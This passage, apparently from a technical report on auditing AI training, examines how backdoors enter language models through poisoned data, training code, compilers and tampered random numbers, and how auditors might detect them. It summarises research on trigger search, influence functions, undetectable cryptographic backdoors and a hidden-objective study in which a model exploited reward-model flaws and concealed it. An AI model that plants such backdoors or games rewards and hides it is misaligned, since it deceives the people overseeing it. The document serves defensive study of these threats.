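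The assumption that models learn backdoors early also seems to fail when the poison is very sparse. According to Anthropic's account of the 250-document experiment, the 2-billion-parameter model began to respond to the trigger after about 45% of its training, the two largest after 55% to 60%, and the smallest after about 75%. By then the models had learned a great deal of ordinary language. The auditor might do better to look for examples whose losses fall at the same time as each other, including examples the model hasn't trained on yet. Once the model has learned the rule from the first poisoned examples, it should find the later ones easier to predict.

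Even that wouldn't work well for a backdoor that outputs gibberish. The model can learn that random tokens follow the trigger, but it can't predict which ones, so the loss on these documents stays high. The method is better suited to a backdoor with a fixed response, such as "the museum is closed".

### Tracing an output back to its source

Sometimes the auditor starts with a suspicious output, perhaps from a user's complaint. Influence functions estimate which training examples made that output more likely. In simplified form, the influence of a training example d on an output z is

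I(d, z) ≈ ∇L(z; W)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d; W)

The two gradients describe which changes to the weights would make z and d less likely. H⁻¹ adjusts for the curvature of the loss, because a change of the same size can affect the loss a lot in one direction and very little in another. If the resulting score is large and positive, training on d pushed the model towards producing z. The auditor calculates this score for many training examples and reads those that score highest.

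For a large model, H is too big to calculate exactly, so researchers approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched a corpus of 160 billion tokens, without first narrowing it down, for the examples that had influenced an 8-billion-parameter model.

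Chang and colleagues also found that ordinary text search was better at finding the passages that stated a given fact, which were often not the examples that most influenced an answer. An investigator should probably begin with text search. If a log shows the museum's chatbot giving the wrong hours to someone who mentioned a purple teapot, a search for that phrase finds all 300 poisoned pairs. Influence functions would be more useful for a trigger based on meaning, where the poisoned examples may share no words with the suspicious prompt. Their estimates can be fragile, though. Grosse and colleagues found that a passage's influence fell almost to zero when the order of its key phrases was reversed.

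This method requires a suspicious output to trace, so investigators can use it to explain a backdoor after an incident but not to start searching for an unknown one.

### Trying the candidates on the model

An auditor can try each candidate trigger on the model, so a search of the data doesn't have to identify the trigger with certainty. *ToxScreen* measured how well this testing works on models with known backdoors. It added each of about 24,000 random tokens, and the real trigger, to about 150 prompts, then ranked these candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. Across 28 combinations of model and backdoor, the real trigger ranked first 14 times and in the top three 17 times. Three methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never found the real one and produced jailbreaks instead.

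The team put the real trigger on the list. A defender who has only the weights can't be sure of including it, but an auditor with complete data can if the trigger is a phrase, because the phrase occurs somewhere in the data. If a phrase count produced 10,000 candidates, trying each on 150 prompts would take 1.5 million responses, which is manageable, while trying every possible five-token string is not.

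The test is less useful when the model misbehaves easily. In one of the 28 cases, a safety classifier based on Qwen3-4B labelled harmful requests as safe for 97% of the random candidates, so the real trigger ranking first was not informative. In another, 344 candidates ranked above the real trigger. The team could remove many false positives by measuring how strongly each candidate suppressed the link between the input and the weights responsible for the normal behaviour. Planted triggers usually suppressed this link more than accidental jailbreaks did.

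Training data gives the auditor another way to check whether particular examples caused a suspected trigger. *ToxScreen* trained a clean twin of each model on the same data without the poisoned examples. When the trigger stood out in a backdoored safety classifier, nothing comparable appeared in its twin. The defender considered in that paper couldn't train such a twin, but an auditor with the full transcript can remove the suspicious examples and repeat the training. If the behaviour disappears, those examples probably caused it. This is practical for fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, but much too expensive for the original training of a large model.

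Candidates can also be useful when they are slightly wrong. One backdoor in *ToxScreen* responded to various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and in Llama-3.1-8B it also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with a success rate of up to 97%. An auditor who suspected a trigger related to American politicians would have found the backdoor even without trying Biden's name. Kaneko's proof suggests that an auditor with enough examples of inputs that do and don't activate a backdoor can reconstruct the trigger's rule. Another backdoor in the collection made the model speak badly of a public figure whenever he was mentioned. It had no special trigger phrase, so the auditor would have to try people's names, and the data might contain millions of them.

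### Finding when the behaviour arose

Once the auditor knows a trigger that works, the checkpoints can show when the model began to respond to it. Suppose there are 1,000 checkpoints, and the behaviour persists once the model has learned it. The auditor tests the middle checkpoint. If the backdoor works there, the model learned it in the first half of training, and otherwise in the second half. Each test halves the remaining range, so about ten tests are enough (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The auditor then only has to examine the segment of training between two consecutive checkpoints.

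Testing a trigger that works only occasionally may require many prompts. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor with 2,500 documents, and it succeeded on 1.4% of prompts when each was tried 32 times. An auditor would need about 210 prompts, each also tried 32 times, for a 95% chance of seeing the backdoor work at least once.

If an insider poisoned a single batch, the segment in which the behaviour appears should contain the poison. Finding that segment helps much less when the poison is scattered. If 250 poisoned documents are spread over 1,000 segments, most segments contain none. In Anthropic's measurements, models began to respond only after encountering somewhere between 100 and 250 poisoned documents. The segment in which the behaviour appears may hold one of these documents or none, and the auditor has to search everything that came before it.

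Hu and colleagues' results show how the search could lead to the wrong data. After pretraining, their models rarely issued the planted command because they hadn't yet learned the conversation format that the agent would use. The next stage taught them that format with clean examples, and the backdoor appeared. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it worked for 92% of prompts with the more successful trigger. An auditor testing successive checkpoints would wrongly conclude that the model had learned the behaviour during this clean stage. The auditor could avoid this by giving each pretraining checkpoint the same brief fine-tuning before testing it, although ten quick tests would then become ten short training runs.

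The behaviour may also appear, fade and return. Souly and colleagues' language switch faded at different rates depending on how they had mixed the poisoned and clean data. If a behaviour does return, repeatedly halving the range will still find a point where it appeared, but that may not be the first.

### An auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested investigators with and without access to a model's training data in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a study led by Anthropic. They trained the model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning. They first trained it on invented documents that described these flaws, such as a supposed tendency to give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of the flaws. The model also exploited other flaws that it had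 encountered only in the documents, and it learned to avoid disclosing what it was doing.

Four teams then looked for anything worrying about the model without knowing what its makers had done. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and didn't find it. The successful teams searched the data, tested the model's behaviour and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that are easier to interpret.

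The data was valuable because it contained an explanation. A chatbot that adds chocolate to a savoury dish is odd, but a document stating that reward models favour recipes with chocolate explains why it does so and suggests what else to test. Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents might be similarly useful, because they state the link between trigger and command outright. Such prose may be hard to filter automatically, but an investigator who finds it can understand it immediately.

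The game doesn't isolate the data's contribution, because every team that had the data also had the weights. It also used only one model, whose objective affected its behaviour without a secret trigger, so the teams had more odd behaviour to investigate than they would have had with a backdoor. They also benefited from training documents that discussed the hidden objective in plain English.

### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

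Developers already filter their data, which removes some poison. Graf and colleagues simulated adding poisoned comments to web pages and processed the pages as developers do. Only 5.5% of the pages with successfully extracted comments passed the filters for format, language and quality. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%, so the filters were mostly rejecting that kind of page, whether or not it was poisoned. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite the text and improve their data. In the simulation, this step removed the gibberish and repeated instructions but left about two thirds of the planted false claims. An auditor is therefore more likely to encounter poison that reads like ordinary writing.

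In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that training data can pass on a trait even when it contains no reference to it. They told a model that it loved owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on about 10,000 of the remaining sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning. A model trained to be generally harmful passed on that trait in the same way, even after the team had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

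None of the searches described above looks promising here, because the outputs are only numbers and contain no phrase to count. Cloud and colleagues had language models inspect the data for the trait, but this didn't reliably detect it. The effect generally required both models to start from the same weights or very similar ones. Cloud and colleagues explain why with a proof for a simplified case. If the second model starts from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the first model's outputs also moves it towards the first model's other behaviour, or at least not away from it, whatever the outputs are about.

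A love of owls isn't a backdoor, because it needs no trigger. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues (2026) adapted the effect to more realistic data and report that it can plant behaviours that depend on a password. Filters didn't remove the poison, even when the defender knew exactly how the team had made it. Having a different model paraphrase every example didn't stop it either, but Schrodi and colleagues (2025) had earlier found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that small changes such as paraphrasing were usually enough to suppress the effect. The two teams used different kinds of data, so paraphrasing may protect against some versions of the effect and not others.

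The auditor would learn more from knowing where such data came from than from reading it. If the transcript shows that a model generated the examples, the auditor can ask for that model and test it, and can treat the case as more serious if both models started from the same weights. The auditor of the museum's chatbot might discover that another copy of the chatbot's base model wrote the million honest pairs, and could then examine that copy's weights and training history too.

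## What can the training code reveal?

The museum's chatbot could have a backdoor even if the auditor has read the million honest pairs, found nothing wrong and ruled out undeclared data. This is because the code controls what happens between the data file and the weights. For example, the code that loads the questions might add "purple teapot" to a few of them and change the answers to match.

Repeating the training with the developer's code won't reveal this, because the code will alter the same questions again. So the auditor has to examine the code itself. A training program is far shorter than the data, perhaps a few thousand lines, but it relies on libraries and compilers that are too long for anyone to read in full.

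### Where a backdoor can enter

Researchers have planted backdoors through many parts of the training software. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) lists examples in the loss function, the routine that chooses the next batch, the routines that alter examples to add variety, the compiler, and quantisation, which rounds the weights to save memory. The table sets out what an auditor would look for in each part. The computation graph is the full set of operations a model performs, with the connections between them.

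| Part of the code | What a backdoor there changes | Trace it may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Model architecture | The calculation that turns an input into an output | Extra operations in the code and the graph, but possibly nothing in the weights |
| Loss function | The error that training tries to reduce | An extra term or extra passes through the model, and weights that a standard loss doesn't reproduce |
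| Data loading and filtering | Which examples the model trains on, in what form and order | Batches that differ from the logged data, or a filter with unexplained exceptions |
| Random-number generation | The starting weights and the order of the data | Numbers that a public generator doesn't produce from the declared seed |
| Optimiser | How gradients change the weights | Weight changes that the gradients don't explain |
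| Checkpoint handling | The weights after training has produced them | A saved or rounded copy that differs from the training result in its numbers or behaviour |
| Libraries and compilers | Any of the above, with no change to the developer's code | A compiled program or graph that differs from a clean build |

An auditor can miss some of these traces by logging examples as they leave the data file, because a later routine may alter them. The log should record each batch as it enters the model. Even unaltered examples can do harm if someone chooses their order. Langford and colleagues cite work from 2021 that imitated the effect of a trigger by rearranging clean data. Calculating the random seed from the dataset prevents the developer from choosing the order. It also limits tampering with the random numbers, which in theory can plant a backdoor that nobody could find in the weights.

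Quantisation happens after training, so the auditor should test both the last checkpoint and the rounded copy that people will use. Opening a checkpoint can be risky, because some file formats can contain code as well as numbers. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, describes model files that run commands as soon as someone loads them. It recommends opening untrusted files in isolation and allowing only operations on an approved list.

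### Backdoors in the architecture

A network's architecture consists of its layers, the operations in each layer and the connections between them. Training sets the weights but doesn't change the architecture. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, showed that a backdoor in the architecture can therefore survive retraining from scratch on clean data. Their backdoor responded to a checkerboard pattern in an image by making the classifier's answer almost random. It didn't always activate, and training sometimes disabled it.

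Langford and colleagues removed these limits. Their backdoors respond to any pattern the attacker chooses and can force a particular answer. In simplified form, such a model calculates

output = (1 − d(x)) · f(x; W) + d(x) · y\*

where f is the ordinary network with weights W, y\* is the attacker's chosen output, and d(x) is a test that equals 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The test has no weights, so training can't alter it. If the trigger never occurs in the training data, d(x) is always 0 during training and the formula reduces to f(x; W). The model then learns exactly what a clean model would learn. Langford and colleagues confirmed this by training clean and backdoored networks from the same seed. The final weights matched bit for bit.

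This attack defeats nearly every check in the earlier sections. The data contains no poison, an exact rerun of the training reproduces every checkpoint, and scanning the weights finds nothing because they are the same as a clean model's. The only evidence is in the code and the computation graph.

But clean weights also give the auditor a simple remedy. Langford and colleagues trained an ordinary image classifier to 92.96% accuracy and loaded its weights into backdoored versions of the design. The versions with accurate trigger tests performed just as well. The reverse should work too, so an auditor with the weights could remove the backdoor by loading them into a clean copy of the architecture. A clean copy is easy to obtain for a published design but harder for a company's secret one.

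Langford and colleagues distinguish twelve kinds of architectural backdoor, according to three choices:

- The trigger test can use stored constants or only ordinary operations on the input.
- Its signal can travel along a separate path, through the network's normal layers, or in and out of them repeatedly.
- The backdoor can force a chosen answer or merely spoil the correct one.

They built all twelve (2 × 3 × 2) in an image classifier. Each worked on every triggered image without reducing accuracy on images without the trigger. The median backdoor added nine lines of code and made the model 5.4% slower. An auditor could measure that slowdown, but only with a clean version for comparison. One backdoor made the model more than 100 times slower, which anyone would notice.

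Childress and colleagues also count twelve types, but sort them mainly by how they get into the model. Someone can write a backdoor into the design, add it through a compiler, or combine several methods. It can also come from an automated architecture search, in which a program tries many designs and keeps those with the best scores. An attacker who changes the scoring can make the search favour designs with a hidden shortcut. The final code may then contain a connection that no engineer wrote and nobody can explain. To trace it, the auditor needs the history of the search, and Childress and colleagues suggest keeping a tamper-evident log of every candidate design with its seed and score.

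An unusual structure can also be an honest mistake. Servers often process several users' requests together, and a faulty design can let one request affect another. Childress and colleagues describe a scan of 1,680 public model files that found this kind of leak in 269, caused by the misuse of a standard rounding operation. An attacker could build the same leak on purpose to read or change other users' answers.

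*Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bajcsy, Bros and Coudron, NIST, 2024) describes a website where people can plant backdoors in small networks and try to defend against them. One simulation extends the architecture to check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Another makes a minimal change to the source code. The site also offers a defence called proximity analysis. The signature example shows why reading the code can succeed where testing fails. Testers have practically no chance of guessing a valid signature, but a signature check has no ordinary purpose inside a classifier, so an auditor who finds one in the code has good reason to be suspicious.

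### Searching the computation graph

The most direct way to find an architectural backdoor is to compare the model's graph with the intended design. A program can list extra branches, direct links from input to output, and operations that don't appear in the source. The comparison takes little computation and needs no trigger. Removing the extra branch can then work well. According to Childress and colleagues, cutting out the checkerboard branch reduced that backdoor's success rate from 100% to 2%. However, the comparison needs a trustworthy reference design, and it may miss a backdoor spread over many layers in pieces that each look normal.

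Alarms from scans of public repositories can be hard to interpret. The security company Protect AI scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings of all kinds. Some of the flagged files contained structures that looked like architectural backdoors. Childress and colleagues call these confirmed in one passage and suspicious in another. "Suspicious" fits the evidence better, because they also say that no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the hidden branches.

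Other methods search for inputs that activate a hidden branch. They have worked well on image classifiers with simple triggers but do poorly when a backdoor needs several conditions at once. Formal verification instead proves that no input close to a given example can activate the branch. The proof doesn't cover inputs further from the example, and the method becomes impractical above roughly ten million weights. The smallest chatbots have many times more. Childress and colleagues point out that the standard test collections contain mostly backdoors from poisoned data, so there are few reliable detection rates for architectural ones.

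Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) give two such rates in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*. They planted architectural backdoors in models that handle images and text, then measured how much the internal activations changed from one layer to the next. A detector that had learned the normal pattern from clean inputs flagged unusual changes.

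| Model and task | Triggered inputs flagged | Clean inputs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP, finding images that match a description | 92.4% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3-VL, answering questions about images | 100% | 2.6% |

For Qwen3-VL, the method also identified the trigger word as the main cause in 499 of 500 cases, which would be very useful after an alarm. But like the linear probes that detected sleeper agents, this detector reacts only when someone uses the trigger. Even for a deployed model, a 2.6% error rate would mean 26,000 false alarms per million ordinary requests.

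### How often reviewers find the flaw

Experiments suggest that human reviewers would not easily spot nine extra lines. Langford and colleagues showed machine-learning developers common model definitions, some of them backdoored. The developers recognised the backdoored parts as suspicious only 37% of the time. When they chose between two versions without being warned about backdoors, they preferred the backdoored one in 33% of comparisons, and coding style influenced their choice more than the backdoor did. Language models were better than the developers at finding the backdoors.

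Briglia and colleagues repeated the experiment with 14 practitioners, mostly PhD students, and larger models. Each participant had 15 minutes to compare a clean and a backdoored file for each of two models, Qwen3-VL and BLIP. Nobody raised a security concern. Eight participants preferred the backdoored file for Qwen3-VL, and ten preferred the backdoored file for BLIP. The researchers then told them that a backdoor might be present, described how it would behave and gave them five more minutes. One person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP. Several people marked harmless code as suspicious.

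A professional auditor would have far more than 20 minutes for four files, so the detection rate in a real audit could be much higher. But the participants received only the files that mattered, while a real auditor would first have to find them among thousands. Briglia and colleagues treat their results as qualitative evidence, which is reasonable with 14 participants.

Reviewers were still unreliable with more time in Redwood Research's *Research Sabotage in ML Codebases* (2026), a benchmark containing machine-learning research code with deliberate flaws. Three language models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6) tried to identify the sabotaged projects and suggest up to five fixes. Human reviewers did the same with a report from GPT-5.2, 15 minutes to read the research paper, and an hour and 45 minutes to study the code.

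Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best reviewer when it could run experiments as well as read, with an AUROC of 0.77 (0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect). Its first suggested fix was correct for 42% of the sabotaged projects, and at least one of its five suggestions was correct for 53%.

These flaws alter research results rather than put backdoors in a model, so the success rates may not apply to backdoors. Newer models may also do better. Still, if a reviewer with this success rate found no problems, that would be weak evidence that the code is safe.

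### Restricting what the code can do

An auditor can rely less on spotting malicious lines by limiting the form that the code may take. Baker and colleagues propose this as part of what they call data and code validation, in an appendix to their paper on international agreements. They want to prevent a developer from using malicious code or data in four ways:

- to fake a repetition of the training, for example by loading finished weights hidden in the data instead of calculating them
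- to pad a program with useless instructions, so that the developer can account for computation it used elsewhere
- to teach the model a backdoor that makes safety evaluations misleading
- to disguise the task that a model is learning, for example by obscuring biological sequences in its data

For the training code, they suggest a fixed structure. The developer splits the code into separate functions that must fit the usual form of training:

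g(i) = ∇L( f(X(i); W(i)) )

W(i+1) = W(i) + u( g(1), …, g(i) )

X(i) is a batch of data, f is the model, g(i) is the gradient, and u is the update rule, which turns gradients into a weight change. The auditor runs each function in isolation and passes the results between them. The update rule receives only gradients and has to be short, perhaps under 10,000 characters, so it can't simply copy in weights hidden in the data. The auditor can also replace the developer's gradient calculation with a trusted one and check that the results agree.

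This structure leaves little room for tampering with the optimiser. It restricts the model and the loss function far less, and an architectural backdoor is part of the model. The backdoors that Langford and colleagues built would fit the required form. The structure still helps the auditor, who can spend most of the available time on the part of the code that turns inputs into outputs.

Baker and colleagues also suggest formally proving properties of the code and having a capable AI model inspect it. They concede that formal proofs may severely restrict how engineers write code and slow their work. Redwood Research's results suggest that inspection by AI isn't yet dependable. Developers could also store their programs for auditors to examine later with better methods, which might deter a developer who expects its code to matter for years.

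Baker and colleagues argue that finding malicious code in a repeated training run may be much easier than finding backdoors in general, because the auditor only has to check that the code behaves properly on the inputs used in that run. The argument is sound for detecting a faked repetition, but it doesn't help with the museum's chatbot, where the auditor worries about an input that may never have occurred in training.

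To check data, Baker and colleagues propose comparing the frequency of words and other patterns with what is normal, tracing a random sample to its origin, measuring how well an existing model predicts the text, and having a model read it. The first three would probably miss poison as sparse as the 300 teapot pairs. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that unusual data may be legitimate, since languages and training methods vary, and that someone may have planted a message in a public dataset or compromised a supplier. They say that requiring old public datasets would make such a plan impractically slow but might make the model perform worse. They conclude that validating data and code can strengthen other checks but can't verify compliance by itself.

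### From source code to the program that ran

Auditors read source code, but chips run machine code, which compilers produce from the source. A developer could show the auditor clean source and train the model with a different program. If someone has tampered with the compiler, the developer might not know that the program differs from the source.

A reproducible build addresses part of this problem. Compiling the same source twice can produce slightly different files, because the compiler may record the time or process files in a different order. A reproducible build removes these differences, so the same source and tools always produce the same file. The auditor can then compile the source they have read and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the developer's program. If the hashes match, the developer's program is identical to one compiled from that source. This doesn't work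 for components that a supplier distributes only in compiled form, because the auditor has no source to compile.

A match also proves little if both parties used the same corrupted compiler. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the program that checks users' passwords. When it compiles a new version of itself, it adds the code for both behaviors to that version. The attacker can then delete the malicious lines from the compiler's source. Anyone who reads that source will find nothing wrong, but each new compiler built with the old one will still insert the backdoor.

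Childress and colleagues describe ImpNet, a backdoor that adds a hidden branch to a neural network while a compiler translates it for a particular chip. The source code and the trained weights remain clean. Langford and colleagues consider backdoors of this kind almost impossible to detect. Childress and colleagues are more hopeful, because a compiler translates a model in stages and an auditor can compare the model's graph of operations before and after each stage. An operation with no counterpart in the earlier graph needs an explanation. But compilers legitimately merge and rearrange operations to make a model faster, so the auditor can't expect the graphs to match exactly.

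Diverse double-compiling, which Childress and colleagues also recommend, tests the compiler itself. To test compiler A, the auditor compiles its source with an unrelated compiler B, then uses the resulting compiler to compile A's source again. If A has no backdoor and its build is reproducible, the result should be identical to the binary A produces from its own source. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, the two files will differ, unless B contains a matching backdoor.

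Once the auditor has a trusted build, they can use it to repeat a training segment and check whether the developer's program behaved as its source code specifies. A changed loss function or optimiser should produce different weights, which the auditor can detect if the difference exceeds the hardware noise. This check would not reveal a dormant branch in the architecture, because the branch has no effect until the trigger appears. An auditor who can download the weights can avoid that problem by running them only with the trusted build. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, the auditor needs other evidence of which program is running there, such as a record signed by the hardware.

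## Are there backdoors that no such audit could find?

Some simple kinds of neural network can contain backdoors that no audit of the training code, data and transcripts could find, unless the auditor can verify where the random numbers used in training came from. The proofs come from cryptography, and each applies only to certain models and to an auditor with certain access. They don't cover backdoors taught through poisoned examples, where the attacker is in a weaker position.

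### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it turn any application into a nearly identical one that the model will approve, perhaps by changing the last digits of the requested amount. It could then sell this service to applicants.

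Their definition compares two training procedures. One is honest. The other produces a model and a key, and whoever holds the key can slightly change any input so that the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell which procedure a model came from. For every efficient test A,

| Pr[A(honest model) = 1] − Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1] | ≤ negl(n)

Here n is the security parameter, which works like the length of a key. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and negl(n) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n. An auditor who thinks there is a 1% chance of a backdoor before such a test should still put it at about 1% afterwards.

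A backdoor is black-box undetectable if tests that can only send the model inputs and read its outputs cannot detect it. It is white-box undetectable if tests with access to the complete model, including every weight, cannot detect it either.

### A trigger that only the attacker can produce

The first construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Anyone with the matching public key can check them. The backdoored model treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature:

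output = the attacker's chosen answer, if the signature is valid
output = h(x), otherwise

where h is the original model. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can add a black-box undetectable backdoor of this kind to a model from any training procedure, provided that secure signature schemes exist. This is a mild assumption. Such schemes exist if there are any one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

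Testing won't reveal this backdoor, because even an auditor with all the weights couldn't find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that someone who watches the attacker use many signed inputs still can't make a new one. A trigger phrase like "purple teapot" lacks this property, since anyone who overhears it can use it.

However, the proof doesn't rule out that an auditor could notice the signature check inside the model. Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide it. They show how to build one from ordinary network layers, so the code might look normal, but they don't claim that the weights would. A training transcript should help, because we wouldn't expect honest training on the declared data to produce a signature check. The developer would then have to explain how those weights arose.

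Further training may not remove the backdoor. The signature check contributes nothing to the output on ordinary inputs, so gradient descent should leave its weights unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove, more generally, that anyone can rewrite a network so that gradient descent doesn't change it at all. The rewritten network contains three copies of the original and takes a majority vote. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy, so the output stays the same and every gradient is zero. A developer would soon notice that such a model couldn't learn, but would be less likely to notice a signature check that stayed the same while the rest of the model learned.

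### A backdoor in the random numbers

The second construction is more serious for an audit, because it is white-box undetectable. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, which trains a network with one hidden layer. The developer fills the first layer with random numbers and never changes them. Training sets only the output weights. The model is

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

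where the gᵢ are lists of random weights from a normal distribution, the bᵢ are random shifts, and the wᵢ are the trained weights. A dishonest developer takes the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution that depends on a secret key. Adding the key to an input reverses the sign of every cosine (almost exactly), which reverses the model's answer.

An auditor could tell these numbers from honestly chosen ones only by solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers, and the encryption meant to resist such computers relies on that difficulty. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

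The developer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An auditor who reads the data will find no poison, and one who repeats the training from the recorded starting weights will reproduce every checkpoint. The starting weights will also pass an efficient statistical test like the one in Proof-of-Learning. Publishing the random numbers doesn't reveal the tampering, because they look random.

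The construction has weaknesses as a practical attack. The same key works on every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and recover the key. The construction also depends on a first layer that stays fixed, while most networks train all their layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The key also gives the attacker little that others couldn't get, since *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than the key.

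### Deep networks and unlimited computation

Bogdanov and colleagues avoid this last problem and extend the result to networks with many layers. Their backdoor is also statistically undetectable, which means that even an auditor with unlimited computing power would do little better than guess. The network has to meet three conditions:

- The first layer consists of random numbers from a normal distribution, stays fixed during training, and has fewer outputs than inputs.
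- The rest of the network is bi-Lipschitz. A small change in what enters it can't cause a very large change in the output, and a large change can't disappear.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

The key to this backdoor is a pattern that the attacker can add to any input while leaving the model's output almost the same. An image-matching system, for example, might treat an altered picture like the original. Bogdanov and colleagues say that this could cause false or missed matches in sensitive systems. But the attacker can't choose the output, so this backdoor couldn't make the museum's chatbot say that the museum is closed.

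An honestly generated random layer almost certainly contains patterns like this too, but no efficient method can find one if the usual lattice assumptions hold. A dishonest developer chooses the pattern first and then generates random weights to suit it. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help an auditor much, because an auditor who found such a pattern still couldn't tell whether anyone had planted it.

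Models with and without a planted pattern differ slightly. If the first layer has n inputs and m outputs, no test can tell them apart with an advantage of more than about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. A simple test that comes close to this limit is to add up the squares of all the first-layer weights. The total tends to be a little lower when there is a planted pattern.

Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated their backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing. Their first layer had 784 inputs and 256 outputs, which makes √(m/n) about 0.57, so the theorem guarantees little secrecy at this size. They leave the exact level of secrecy to future work. A very strong planted pattern would lower the sum of squares by about 256, while random variation has a standard deviation of about 634. An auditor using only that test would be right about 58% of the time, compared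 with 50% for guessing.

Bogdanov and colleagues also tried to find planted patterns with standard algorithms. In a layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the planted pattern produced an output of size 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best pattern that three of the algorithms found produced 0.03. This gives the attacker an enormous advantage, but a pattern that strong would be very unlikely to occur in an honest layer of this size, so they acknowledge that planting one is statistically detectable. They think efficient tests would plausibly still miss such patterns, but they haven't proved it.

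Neither paper's white-box result covers an ordinary chatbot, whose developer trains every layer, including the first. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 extension to a class of language models, but even the models without backdoors must contain obfuscated programs, which are scrambled so that nobody can understand them. The method is also far too slow to use. They cite two papers from May 2026 that cover more practical image classifiers, with weaker guarantees.

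### Would a public seed help?

Both white-box constructions work only if the developer controls the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to prevent this. The auditor can supply the numbers, the developer can prove that it generated them correctly, or several servers can generate them together, which works if at least one of them is honest. For a similar purpose, Choi and colleagues propose calculating the seed from the dataset.

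Such a seed should close the channel for both constructions. A developer could try many seeds to find one that suits its key, but would almost certainly fail. Suppose it chooses a pattern for the 784-by-256 layer and wants the pattern to shift every output by less than half a standard deviation, which would be a very weak backdoor. The chance that a seed achieves this is about 38% for one output and 0.38²⁵⁶, or roughly 10⁻¹⁰⁷, for all 256. The 32-bit number that developers may choose in Choi and colleagues' scheme allows only about four billion attempts.

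A public seed covers only the random numbers generated from it. The auditor has to check the code for other sources, such as the computer's clock, which the program might use when it randomly switches off parts of the network during training. If the developer starts from an existing model, the auditor can't learn from the new run's seed how someone chose the older model's starting weights. Choi and colleagues' seed also can't cover the data that a model produces during reinforcement learning.

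Even perfect control of the random numbers would not constrain the developer's other decisions. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that their remedies suit a provider that supplies only computing power and follows the customer's instructions. They consider it much harder to guard against a provider that also supplies expertise, and so chooses the architecture, the settings and perhaps the data.

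### Why poisoned data can't hide a cryptographic trigger

Most attackers in the earlier sections can't choose the starting weights. The outsider who posts teapot pairs on a forum, for example, controls only some of the training examples. Kaneko proves that such an attacker can't use a trigger rule as hard to learn as a signature check.

Let V be the trigger rule, so V(x) = 1 if x activates the backdoor and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker has a set S of examples labelled according to this rule. In the museum's case, a label is the choice between the false answer and the normal one. Kaneko assumes that nothing else in the training depends on V, including the architecture, the starting weights and the random numbers. The proof then has three steps:

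1. Training on S produces a model, Train(S), that shows the planted behaviour on triggered inputs and rarely on others.
2. Let B be a check that runs a model on an input and reports whether the planted behaviour appears. Then h(x) = B(Train(S), x) predicts whether x is a trigger. It is wrong no more often than the larger of the backdoor's two error rates, on triggered and on ordinary inputs.
3. The attacker's training procedure has therefore learned V from labelled examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn V too.

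So if no efficient method can learn a rule from examples, no efficient attacker can teach that rule to a model through poisoned labels. A secret key doesn't change this. If the key is part of the input, a defender with full access can read it. If it is in the weights, it can only have got there through the labels, so the proof still applies. The result also covers data calculated from these labelled examples, including poisoned preference ratings in reinforcement learning.

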